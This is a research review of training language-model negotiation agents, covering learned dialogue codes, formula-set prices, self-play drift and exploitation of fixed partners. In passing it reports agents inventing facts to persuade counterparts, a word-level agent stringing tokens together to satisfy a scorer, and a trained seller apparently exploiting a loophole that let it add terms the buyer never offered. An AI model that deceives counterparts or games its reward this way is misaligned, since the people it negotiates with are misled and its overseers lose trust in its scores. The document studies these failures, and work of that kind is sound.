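Writing dialogue acts by hand takes work, and a new task needs a new list. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) instead had a network learn a set of codes from human Deal or No Deal conversations. For each pool of objects, the network sorted messages into 50 codes. It was trained to choose codes that predicted the next message and the likely deal, but not to reproduce the message itself. Messages with different wording could therefore share a code if they led to the same deal. For example, "i want the hat" shared a code with a longer message that also offered the partner all the books and balls.

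A separate network turns the chosen code into a sentence. It never receives the agent's private values, so the strategy can affect the sentence only through the code. During reward training, Yarats and Lewis froze everything except the network that picks the code.

This design did only slightly better in Yarats and Lewis's tests with people, which covered 1,415 dialogues, including some between two humans. After reward training, the agent scored 6.26 points and people rated its language 3.60 out of 5, compared with 6.01 and 3.52 for a word-by-word agent. Reward training had lowered both language ratings by less than 0.1. The difference in repetition was larger, with the agent sending the same message more than once in 1 percent of dialogues, compared with 12 percent for an end-to-end agent trained on a mixture of reward and human examples. Yarats and Lewis published no agreement rates, so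 readers can't tell from the scores how often people walked away.

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, used a much larger set of codes, which they called latent actions. Each code has ten symbols, each with twenty possible values, giving $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, combinations. One network reads the conversation and chooses the code, and another writes the message. The reward updates only the network that chooses the code.

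They compared this agent with a word-level one on Deal or No Deal, using a simulated partner. Like Facebook's agent, the word-level agent received supervised updates during its reward training.

| Agent | Perplexity on human dialogues | Score | Agreement rate | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level, reward | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
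| Latent actions, imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, reward | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent won slightly more points, but it used only five different sentences across 200 test scenarios. It had learned to keep asking for the hat and ball until the simulated partner gave in. In one dialogue it said "I need the hat and ball" three times and got all 10 points. The latent-action agent asked about preferences, varied its offers and sometimes insisted on an important object. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either agent with people, so their results don't show whether the latent-action agent's more varied tactics would have worked on a human.

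The researchers also trained agents to help people with travel and other bookings. The word-level agent completed 79.1 percent of tasks and the latent-action agent 79.2 percent, but the word-level agent's perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, while the latent-action agent's rose only from 4.05 to 5.22. The word-level agent had learned to string together train numbers and place names to satisfy the scoring program, whereas the latent-action agent did equally well in readable English.

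Freezing the writer doesn't fully prevent language drift. The writer has learned to handle only the codes that appeared during imitation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the symbols with continuous numbers, reward training was often unstable. They suspect this training led the agent to choose codes that hadn't appeared during imitation. Their design also lets reward change how the agent interprets its partner's messages, whereas He and colleagues' parser is fixed. If two agents with Zhao and colleagues' design trained together, they could still learn to give each other's messages private meanings.

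### What a list of acts leaves out

A short list of acts leaves out much of what people say when they bargain. In the television dialogue, the seller offers to deliver the set for free at $245, but the parser from He and colleagues records only counter(245). The buyer then asks for $225 with delivery, which the parser records as counter(225). A manager working from these acts can't trade delivery against price, because none of them represents delivery. The retriever may still choose a human-written sentence that promises delivery, and the agent will then have made an offer that its manager didn't select.

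The parser can also misread simple replies. Its rules treat "no" as a sign of disagreement and accept "deal" as agreement only if no such sign is present. "No problem, deal" would therefore not count as agreement.

He and colleagues didn't intend the acts to capture a message's full meaning. Their retriever uses the preceding message as well as the act, so it has some chance of answering a question that the manager receives only as "inquire". The answer about utilities shows how easily the retriever can fail to do so.

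A stronger argument for training the strategy separately is that people can inspect it. A developer who sees the same counter-offer five times in a row knows that the manager is refusing to compromise, and can replace its price with one set by a rule. The same habit is much harder to find and change in a network that produces only words. Learned codes can cover more kinds of message, but they are harder to inspect because someone has to read a sample of the sentences each code produces and guess what it means.

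### Prices by formula, sentences by language model

Large language models remove the need for a retriever, since they can write a suitable sentence for almost any dialogue act. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a small planner to choose among eleven bargaining strategies and had a frozen language model write the messages. The planner chose only the strategy, so the language model still had to set the price. Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, likewise planned moves and then wrote messages to fit them.

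Other systems don't let the language model set the price. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) used a fixed schedule to set a buyer's offers and a language model to put them into words. The schedule starts at half the buyer's budget and rises in equal steps, whatever the seller does. With this method, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67 to 88.88 percent. But *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that the method often did worse than a plain language-model agent. When the buyer's budget was far above the seller's cost, or the seller was impatient, the fixed steps could lead to long negotiations that failed.

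*FishBargain* (2025), a seller's assistant for the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, draws its counter-offers at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also separates strategy from wording in its test opponents. A simulator sets the action and price, and the language model is instructed to repeat that price exactly and add no new information.

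Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed a more flexible formula for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies and want to pay them as little as possible. In round $t$ of $T$, the broker offers

$$r_{\min}+\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}(r_{\text{target}}-r_{\min}) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \beta=\frac{3}{100s}$$

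where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest rate, $r_{\text{target}}$ is the rate the broker hopes to settle at, and $s$ is the gap between them as a fraction of the lowest rate. A wide gap makes $\beta$ small, which keeps the offers low until late in the negotiation.

This can make the broker lower its offer if the target changes partway through. Suppose the lowest rate is $1,800, the target is $1,854 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3 percent, so $\beta$ is 1 and the third offer is about $1,816. If fuel prices then push the target up to $1,962, the gap becomes 9 percent and $\beta$ falls to one third. The formula's fourth offer would be $1,810, which is lower than the third even though the broker can now afford to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues instead have their system find the first round on the new curve whose offer is at least as high as the broker's last one. Here that is round five, so the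 broker offers $1,820 and continues from there. They prove that the broker never lowers an offer, however often the target changes.

They compared the formula with a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. Both negotiated over invented loads with five kinds of software agent playing the trucking company. The formula reached agreement 64.4 percent of the time and the language model 69.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In completed deals, the formula saved 69.0 percent of the available price range and the language model 64.2 percent. If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the two are almost equal, at 44 and 45 percent. The language model went back on an offer an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, though its instructions didn't forbid this.

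The formula reached agreement with only 4 percent of the carriers that barely moved from their opening price, compared with 33 percent for the language model. These tests also provide little evidence about the wording. When language models later played the carriers, the broker sent template messages and used no language model of its own.

Researchers who train language models end to end object to having a separate system set the price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that external price generators "remove the agent's autonomous strategic agency". In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also reject separating strategy from wording, and train persuasion together with the search for the best buyer. Their seller must choose which of several customers to talk to and which product to offer each one, so its questions can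 affect which sale it makes.

These agents write the message and the formal price offer in separate fields, but one network produces both, so the reward still shapes the wording.

For a freight company that has to explain its prices, the main attraction may be that the language model doesn't choose them. Nguyen and colleagues' formula never processes the carrier's messages, so hidden instructions in them can't raise its offer. But it also can't raise its offer for a good reason, such as a closed road, unless someone changes the target.

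## Do large language models drift when they bargain with copies of themselves?

Large language models can train against copies of themselves for several rounds and still write English that people understand. In the main experiment, by Liao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reached deals with people far more often after this training, but the deals were no better. Its dialogues also became less varied, and under one reward the copies settled on a private convention that almost never worked with a human partner. Newer systems have collapsed in other ways, but their developers tested them only against software.

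### Ten rounds of self-play with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it was the most capable model that the public could fine-tune at the time. They gave it the rules of Deal or No Deal but no example dialogues, because in early trials it copied the negotiating style of any examples it saw. Each round of training had three steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which produces 1,000 transcripts, one from each player's side.
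2. The researchers keep the transcripts in which the player scored above the round's average.
3. They fine-tune the model to imitate those transcripts and use the result in the next round.

The method, called filtered behaviour cloning, uses no human dialogues and no KL penalty. The researchers ran it for up to ten rounds under three rewards. If a player's items are worth $X$ points to them and the partner's items are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

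$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

With $\lambda=0$, the game is the usual semi-competitive one. With $\lambda=1$, both players work for the combined score, and with $\lambda=-1$, the game is zero-sum.

About 60 crowd workers played 1,175 games against different versions of the model. Most of their pay came from bonuses for points, so they had a reason to bargain properly. The table shows the results for the first two rewards.

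| Measure | Semi-competitive: before | Semi-competitive: after | Cooperative: before | Cooperative: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in self-play | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreement rate in self-play | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Agreement rate with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal share of all self-play games | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
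| Pareto-optimal share of all games with people | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

Two copies of a model can average at most 7.5 points in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. The trained GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored 4.3 and 8.8 when it played with a copy of itself without this training.

The gains partly carried over to games with people. The cooperative score peaked at 11.6 and had begun to fall before the tenth round. By then, about 90 percent of the cooperative games between copies ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with 38 percent of those with people. Liao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in agreement to people not reading long messages to the end, but concede that writing overly long messages is also a fault in the model.

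### More deals, but not better ones

Before training, GPT-3.5 made basic mistakes in the game. It invented items, forgot its own values and stated splits that contradicted what it had just agreed to. In 56 percent of cooperative games it broke the rules at least once, for example by sending a message and a formal proposal together, and 22 percent of those games ended early after five errors in a row. With ten other wordings of the semi-competitive instructions, the average score never rose above 0.52.

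In the first round, the filter kept every transcript in which the player scored any points, because scores are whole numbers and the semi-competitive average was 0.4. Training therefore began by reinforcing almost anything that led to a deal. After ten rounds, errors occurred in fewer than 1 percent of games.

To find out whether the model had also learned to bargain, Liao and colleagues calculated the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score in semi-competitive games. When the model played with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across games that ended in a deal. In self-play, the corresponding figures were 0.44 and 0.34. As training went on, the model got better deals from copies of itself but not from people.

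The Pareto-optimal rates also show no sign that training produced a better negotiator. Before training, 8.9 percent of semi-competitive games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal and 13.3 percent ended in any deal, so about two thirds of the deals were Pareto-optimal. After training, the figures were 49.0 and 76.5 percent, again about two thirds. Pairs of humans in the original Facebook data managed 77 percent. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the untrained model closed so few deals that those may have been the easy ones. A later model that also closed the hard ones could have improved without its average rising.

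The messages became more consistent. GPT-4 checked each one for lies about the player's values, impossible splits and contradictions of what the players had agreed. The share with any of these faults fell from 27 to 6 percent in semi-competitive games and from 24 to 4 percent in cooperative ones. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deceit that the Facebook researchers reported. However, the check doesn't distinguish lies that look deliberate from simple confusion, so the model may just have become less confused. GPT-4 also disagreed with Liao and colleagues' own judgement on 8 percent of a sample of messages, which is higher than the final fault rate in either type of game.

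Over the rounds, semi-competitive dialogues did become shorter and less varied, with fewer different words and more predictable word sequences. Cooperative dialogues grew much longer, and their vocabulary stayed about the same size or expanded, probably because partners who share a score gain by telling each other everything. In the semi-competitive game, long arguments more often ended without a deal, so the filter removed them.

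Facebook had used perplexity to measure how closely messages resembled human ones, but these researchers made no such measurement. The main evidence that the language didn't drift is that people could make deals with the model. That is a good test of whether offers were clear, but it would miss smaller changes in usage.

### A private convention under strict competition

When each player's reward was their own points minus their partner's, copies of the model reached agreement more and more often in self-play, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4, which it played 100 times per round. In preliminary trials with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal.

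Liao and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model had begun to state its proposals backwards, listing the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it should receive itself. Suppose two copies are dividing one book, one hat and three balls, and agree that the first will take the book and the hat. The first then states three balls, and the second states the book and the hat. The two proposals add up to the whole pool, so the game accepts the deal, although each copy gets what it had promised to the other. A person in the second copy's place would state three balls. The proposals would then add up to six balls when there are only three, and the deal would fail.

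This is semantic drift, even though it affects a formal proposal rather than a sentence.

A simple calculation shows how such a habit can take over. Suppose the copies state their proposals backwards with probability $p$, and the filter keeps a transcript whenever the two statements match. A backwards proposal survives if the partner's is backwards too, which has probability $p$, and an ordinary one survives with probability $1-p$. If the model imitates the surviving transcripts exactly, the odds in the next round are

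$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The reward favours whichever reading of the rules is already more common, so a habit that starts at 40 percent falls to about 4 percent in three rounds, while one that starts at 60 percent rises to about 96 percent.

Real training is noisier, and a small sample can push it in either direction. Liao and colleagues blame the small number of useful games. Positive scores were so rare under strict competition that they relaxed the filter to admit games that ended in a deal worth zero. With so few games to train on, odd strategies had a better chance of dominating. They advise using self-play only when the starting model already succeeds fairly often by the intended means.

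### Does it help to start from human games?

Liao and colleagues also tested whether human dialogues improve the result. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 games from the Facebook collection in which players had scored points, and then ran three rounds of self-play. For comparison, they did the same with a similar number of games that GPT-4 had played against itself. These are the semi-competitive scores:

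| Stage | Human games: self-play | Human games: with people | GPT-4 games: self-play | GPT-4 games: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Round 1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Round 2 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Round 3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

A model trained to imitate 300 human games scored 4.8 with people, about the same as the 4.9 that self-play reached without any human games. Two rounds of self-play then raised the imitation-trained model's score to 5.7. The model that started from GPT-4 games did just as well at its best, but its score with people fell to 3.6 a round later, while its self-play score barely changed.

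The experiment is too small to show that human games make self-play more stable. The 1,175 games with people covered about two dozen versions of the model, or roughly 50 games each if they were spread evenly. If scores vary by about 3 points from game to game, each version's average has a standard error of nearly half a point, and two averages can easily differ by a point through luck. The rise from 4.8 to 5.7 could be chance. The fall from 5.8 to 3.6 is probably too large for that, but it occurred in a single training run, and another run from the same games might not repeat it.

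The comparison is also weak evidence about anchoring during training, because the human games were used only at the start and nothing kept the model close to them afterward. A proper test would add human dialogues or a KL penalty in every round of some runs, then have people judge those runs against runs without either.

### Why did the language hold up?

Liao and colleagues present their results as evidence that agents don't need human examples of the task to keep their language human. They offer three possible explanations but tested none of them.

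One possibility is that ten rounds were too few for the copies to adapt to each other. This is plausible because filtering spreads a habit slowly unless the habit brings a large advantage. Suppose the model uses an odd phrase in 1 percent of games, and the filter keeps 60 percent of those games and 50 percent of the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.2. After ten rounds, the phrase appears in about 6 percent of games, and after thirty, in about 70 percent.

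The older experiments ran for much longer. The sudden collapse in Lu and colleagues' translation game came only after about 150,000 training steps. If half the transcripts passed the filter, GPT-3.5 had about 15,000 updates. The comparison is rough, because an update to a large language model isn't equivalent to one in a small translation network, but ten stable rounds don't prove lasting stability.

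Another explanation is that better language models resist drift. The mathematics experiments by Sullivan and Koller offer some indirect support. Only one model, a version of Qwen, showed almost no extra drift, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. GPT-3.5 was similar, since it already wrote good English and mostly learned to follow the rules of the game. But it was not strong at the task to begin with, reaching a deal with its copy in only 6.8 percent of games.

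The last suggestion is that because a language model learned from text by many people, a copy may behave like a different partner in each game, which would make private habits harder to establish. But the semi-competitive dialogues became less varied, which suggests that training may make the copies more alike and so remove whatever protection their differences gave.

The disagreement with the older view is smaller than it first appears. The Facebook agents had learned all their English from 5,808 dialogues, whereas GPT-3.5's developers had in effect supplied the human data in advance by training it on a vast amount of human writing. Liao and colleagues showed that such a model can go through a short period of self-play without further human examples of the task, at least when the reward gives both sides a reason to agree.

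### Improvement through written advice

A language model can also improve without a change to its parameters. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had two models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, a third model, the critic, read the transcript and gave one player three suggestions. That player saw the advice and its earlier games before playing again. Its opponent, always GPT-3.5, started each game afresh, so only one side could improve.

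Over 500 games, one round of advice raised the average selling price for all three models in the main comparison:

| Seller | Before advice | After the critic's advice | After advice written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The human advice was three suggestions drawn at random from a fixed list of ten, so this result probably understates what a human coach could do. Buyers were harder to improve. GPT-3.5 and Claude-instant barely lowered the price they paid, while Claude-v1.3 lowered it by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00.

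In a longer test, the players went through five rounds of advice. Sellers got higher prices but closed fewer deals, the same trade-off as in the Facebook experiments. The average price leaves out failed negotiations, so it overstates the benefit of the advice. Messages also grew longer with each round. Claude-v1.3 became the wordiest, but GPT-4 got better prices with fewer words and reached deals more often.

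Nothing in this procedure rewards a private code, because the opponent doesn't remember earlier games. The changes were in tactics, which the critics suggested in plain English. They recommended acting surprised at an offer, pausing before a reply, or splitting the difference. One critic told a seller to mention other interested buyers. In its next game, that seller claimed $15 wouldn't cover its costs, although the game as Fu and colleagues describe it involves no costs. Like the phone seller trained on Craigslist dialogues, it became more persuasive partly by making things up.

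### When reasoning or outcomes collapse

More recent systems return to reinforcement learning and use far more games. One of them, SPIRAL, plays noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game. Liu and colleagues found that self-play could nearly eliminate the reasoning that the model writes before each move. In a run that used raw game results as the training signal, this reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 200 steps, and the model output only a move, such as "bet". Its accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 35 to 12 percent at about the same time.

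The repair is to keep a separate running average for each game and each role. If $R$ is the result for one role, its average $b$ and training signal $A$ are

$$b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,R \qquad\qquad A=R-b$$

If the first player wins 70 percent of games, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the first player's average is 0.4. Subtracting that average gives a signal of 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss, so the model no longer gets full credit for an advantage that came with the role. This makes the updates less noisy. With the change, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

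The "thinking collapse" that Liu and colleagues describe differs from drift in messages because it affects text the opponent never sees. Even with the repair, the system didn't produce an especially good negotiator. After training only on the trading game, the model won 39.1 percent of those games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6 percent, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46.2 percent.

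*Breaking the Impasse* describes a case where the results, rather than the reasoning, became uniform. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained models on a fuller version of the same game, with five resources instead of two. With earlier training methods, rewards and game lengths rose normally, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The copies had settled into games that nearly always ended the same way.

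The researchers measure this with match entropy, calculated from the shares of wins, draws and losses:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{o} p_o\ln p_o$$

The normalized entropy of the results is 1 when wins, losses and draws are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. If 98 percent of games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, it is about 0.10. The average result is then also close to a draw, so most games give the model almost no training signal.

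Their method, DEPT, tracks a fast and a slow average of each role's results. When the two averages are close and match entropy is low, it concludes that training has stalled. It then compares the common result with the best average the role has ever had, and rare results with the worst. Suppose a role's current averages are 0, its best was 0.3 and its worst was −0.4. With 98 percent draws, the correction is at about 95 percent strength, and the signals change as follows:

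| Result | Ordinary signal | Corrected signal |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | −0.28 |
| Rare win | 1 | 1.38 |
| Rare loss | −1 | −0.62 |

The correction discourages the usual outcome and allows more unusual play. In the trading game, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 31.9 percent of its games against three commercial models, compared with 17.3 percent under SPIRAL's method. Its messages also varied more in meaning, as measured by a text-similarity model.

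Part of that skill may have depended on the training game's fixed ranking of resources, in which ore, for example, was always worth more than wheat. When the researchers randomised the values and cut the game from ten turns to six, the win rate fell to 17.1 percent, though the shorter game may account for some of the fall.

Neither system used a KL penalty, and neither group tested its models with people. Their fixes keep the training signal useful, but a correction that favours rare outcomes does so whether the play that led to them was clever, rude or incomprehensible. Outside bargaining, *R-Diverse* (2026) also treats false diversity as a main cause of collapse when models train by self-play on reasoning problems.

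### Honest messages and greedy proposals

The trading game rewards only whoever comes out ahead, so it can't show whether self-play teaches agents to find deals that suit both sides. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game that can show this, in which two players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values a coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players each send one message and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

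If both players always claim all the coins, each gets five, and the average score is (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5. If they tell each other their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more, the average is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. Since the valuable hand changes sides, both players score more over time with the second arrangement.

Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play led models from several families to the greedy result. The agents still reported their hands truthfully, but then claimed all the coins. A test for drift or lying would have found no problem, because the messages kept their meaning even though they no longer affected the deal. Cao and colleagues found something similar with selfish agents that started with no language.

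Training for the combined score raised the average to 49.9, but these agents were easy to exploit. Against greedy agents they scored 17.5 and their opponents 50.6. Piche and colleagues got better protection from a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces an agent's usual training signal $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's signal, $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more influence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive and training favours moves that help the partner, whereas if it has done badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner. The agents learned to cooperate, punish greed and then return to cooperation. They averaged 41.6 with their own copies and scored 26.2 to 30.0 against greedy agents.

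The researchers also had agents play some games against earlier versions of themselves. This made a large difference in a version of the game with several items and no messages, where agents became greedy without such opponents. It made no clear difference to the average in the coin game.

These repairs were not reliable, and two of eight training runs still ended in greedy behavior. When the researchers moved the method from Qwen to another model, Olmo3, without adjusting its settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. A large language model's language can therefore still break down in this kind of training, though here the problem was too much randomness rather than too little. Again, all the opponents were software.

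Other recent work suggests that behaviour more often becomes steadier and more uniform. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained a model on negotiations between pairs of assigned characters. The agreement rate rose from about 92 to 97 percent, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 to 1.9 rounds. The worst results improved but the best did not, much as GPT-3.5 had learned to close deals without learning to get better ones.

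*SCARCE* (2026) looked directly for linguistic drift in the private reasoning of coding agents that negotiate with one another. Over four stages, the agents' phrasing hardly changed, but the share of new vocabulary fell from about 50 to 12 percent. Some decline is inevitable because writers need fewer new words the longer they stay on a subject. Two of the models also used more and more institutional language as the stages went on.

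## What do fluent models learn to exploit when the bargaining partner is fixed?

Language models that train against a fixed partner learn to open with extreme offers, concede slowly and declare firm limits. Often these tactics are ordinary hard bargaining and also work on new partners. But one small model trained as a seller learned a stubborn routine that helped against a buyer from the same model family as its training partner but not against a buyer from another family.

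As in the 2017 experiments, a fixed partner prevents a shared private code but still lets the learner exploit the partner's weaknesses. Three studies from 2026 trained models against fixed partners. A fourth, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't name the opponents used in training, but it describes the habits the models learned in the most detail.

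| Study | Models trained | Partner in training | New partners in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4 (Google), four sizes, as sellers | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Qwen3 (Alibaba), 30 billion parameters, as buyer | The same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 |
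| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in both roles | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, on six tasks | Not named | Not named |

None of the four studies tested its agents with people.

### Low openings and firm limits

One of Hua and colleagues' tasks is haggling over Craigslist advertisements, where the buyer has a private target price. The untrained model opened below its target in 3 percent of games. This rose to 71 percent after the model imitated example negotiations, and to 78 percent after reinforcement learning. Most of the change therefore came from imitation, while reinforcement learning lowered the opening offers further and slowed the concessions that followed.

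The researchers reported average offers on a scale that runs from the target price to the list price. For a $275 item with a $209 target, their averages work out as follows:

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and reward | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The buyer gets no extra reward for a price below its target, so opening low helps it finish near the target. In one game with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275, which scored zero. The trained buyer opened at $150, went up to $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190, which received the maximum score.

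The buyer's language changed too. The share of its messages that gave away its target price fell from 52.7 percent before training to 1.0 percent after imitation. With reward training, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose from 3 percent of Craigslist messages to either 13.3 or 23 percent (the paper gives both figures). In a game about job terms, they rose from 2 to 43 percent. About half the trained buyer's Craigslist messages were still polite.

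Some of the new arguments were false. After imitation, the share of messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7 to 29.6 percent, although the game gives the buyer no information about comparable prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model made some of these references up. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a simpler bluff. With a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne, it opened at $10 and later told the seller it could go no higher than $30.

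The largest seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained learned to open with specific contract terms. Before training, it named terms in its first message in 26.0 percent of negotiations. After training at the higher of two speeds, it did so in 99.7 percent, naming about six terms each time. If the buyer had accepted those openings unchanged, they would have been worth 0.757 to the seller on a scale from 0 to 1. The final deals were worth 0.135 less, so the seller kept most of what it asked for. However, the openings may not be what raised its score, because a smaller model gained slightly more from training at the same speed but opened with terms in only 20.7 percent of negotiations.

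A model can bargain hard, starting with an extreme offer, and still reach agreement often. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five commercial and open models, with no further training. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. It closed 95.6 percent of the deals that could have benefited both sides, and its average share of the bargaining range (the gap between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest) was 77.0 percent, both the best results for a seller. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest among the buyers and did worst on both measures, with 24.3 percent of the range and 86.4 percent of the deals. Because the five models differ in many ways, these results don't show that the opening caused o3's success.

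### A seller that beat only one kind of buyer

In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment, sellers negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides want opposite things. On others, each side has its own favourite option, so both can gain by conceding on the terms they care less about. In each turn, the seller writes two or three sentences followed by a coded action, which is either a counter-offer or an acceptance. The buyer reads the sentences and a running list of proposed terms, but not the coded action.

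The reward for a negotiation of $n$ rounds is

$$r=V-0.05f-0.05\,\frac{\max(0,n-9)}{3}$$

where $V$ is the value of the contract to the seller, from 0 to 1, and $f$ is the fraction of its turns with a malformed action. If there is no deal after twelve rounds, $V$ is −0.3. A contract worth 0.6 that takes eleven rounds, with no malformed turns, therefore earns about 0.567. Test scores count only $V$.

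The researchers trained sellers of four model sizes, each at a shared learning rate and again at three times that rate. They also trained the smallest model at ten times the rate. GPT-5.4-mini played the buyer in 80 percent of the training negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. Each seller then faced the same 1,152 test negotiations, which covered 64 scenarios in each of nine types of business, with two buyers per scenario. The training excluded one of these types, used-car sales. The test buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer relative of the training buyers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

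| Seller (effective parameters) | Untrained | Shared rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter model matched them before training and beat both afterwards. Each trained seller comes from a single run, so how much these scores would vary between training runs is unknown.

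At ten times the shared rate, the smallest seller averaged 0.473 across the two buyers, the highest score for its size. Its average gain over the untrained model was 0.050, but it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and lost 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, a loss too small to distinguish from no change.

This seller closed fewer deals than the untrained model, 87.6 percent compared with 93.9, but those deals were worth more to it, 0.582 compared with 0.469. Its score is

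$$0.876\times 0.582-0.124\times 0.3\approx 0.473$$

When negotiations failed, the seller had typically repeated the same refusal to concede on all twelve of its turns. This is much the same tactic as repeating "i need the ball" in the 2018 experiments, though the sentences are longer and more courteous. In scenarios where both the seller and the untrained model reached a deal, the seller's contracts were worth 0.105 more to the seller and 0.105 less to the buyer than the untrained model's, so on average it created no new value.

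The seller's prose also deteriorated. In 91.6 percent of its turns, the text shown to the buyer included a stray bracket from the coded action. It began 53.4 percent of its turns with "I appreciate", up from 16.1 percent before training. Across the test negotiations, it also sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "[mention your specialty]". The buyers could still follow the offers, so these changes don't amount to a private code.

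Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller overfitted to its practice buyers, which rewarded it for refusing to concede, while Claude did not. They tested only one buyer from each family, so they can't tell whether the difference is between the families or just between these two models.

The training program also had a loophole. A seller could add new terms when it accepted an offer, and the program closed the deal on those terms even if the buyer had never offered them. The test program ignored such additions, but 56 percent of this seller's final acceptances in the tests still contained terms that the buyer hadn't offered, compared with at most 5 percent for untrained sellers and those trained at the shared rate. The researchers mention the loophole only as a difference between training and testing, but the seller had probably learned to use it. Practice against a wider range of buyers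 wouldn't have removed the incentive, because the fault was in the training program's rules.

### Why KL didn't flag the failures

All these sellers trained with a KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The researchers also logged how far each seller had moved. Before the experiment, they had set four checks:

1. The deal rate must not collapse while the value of the deals rises.
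2. Malformed turns must not become more common.
3. Negotiations must not keep running to the turn limit.
4. Someone must read a sample of transcripts from every trained seller.

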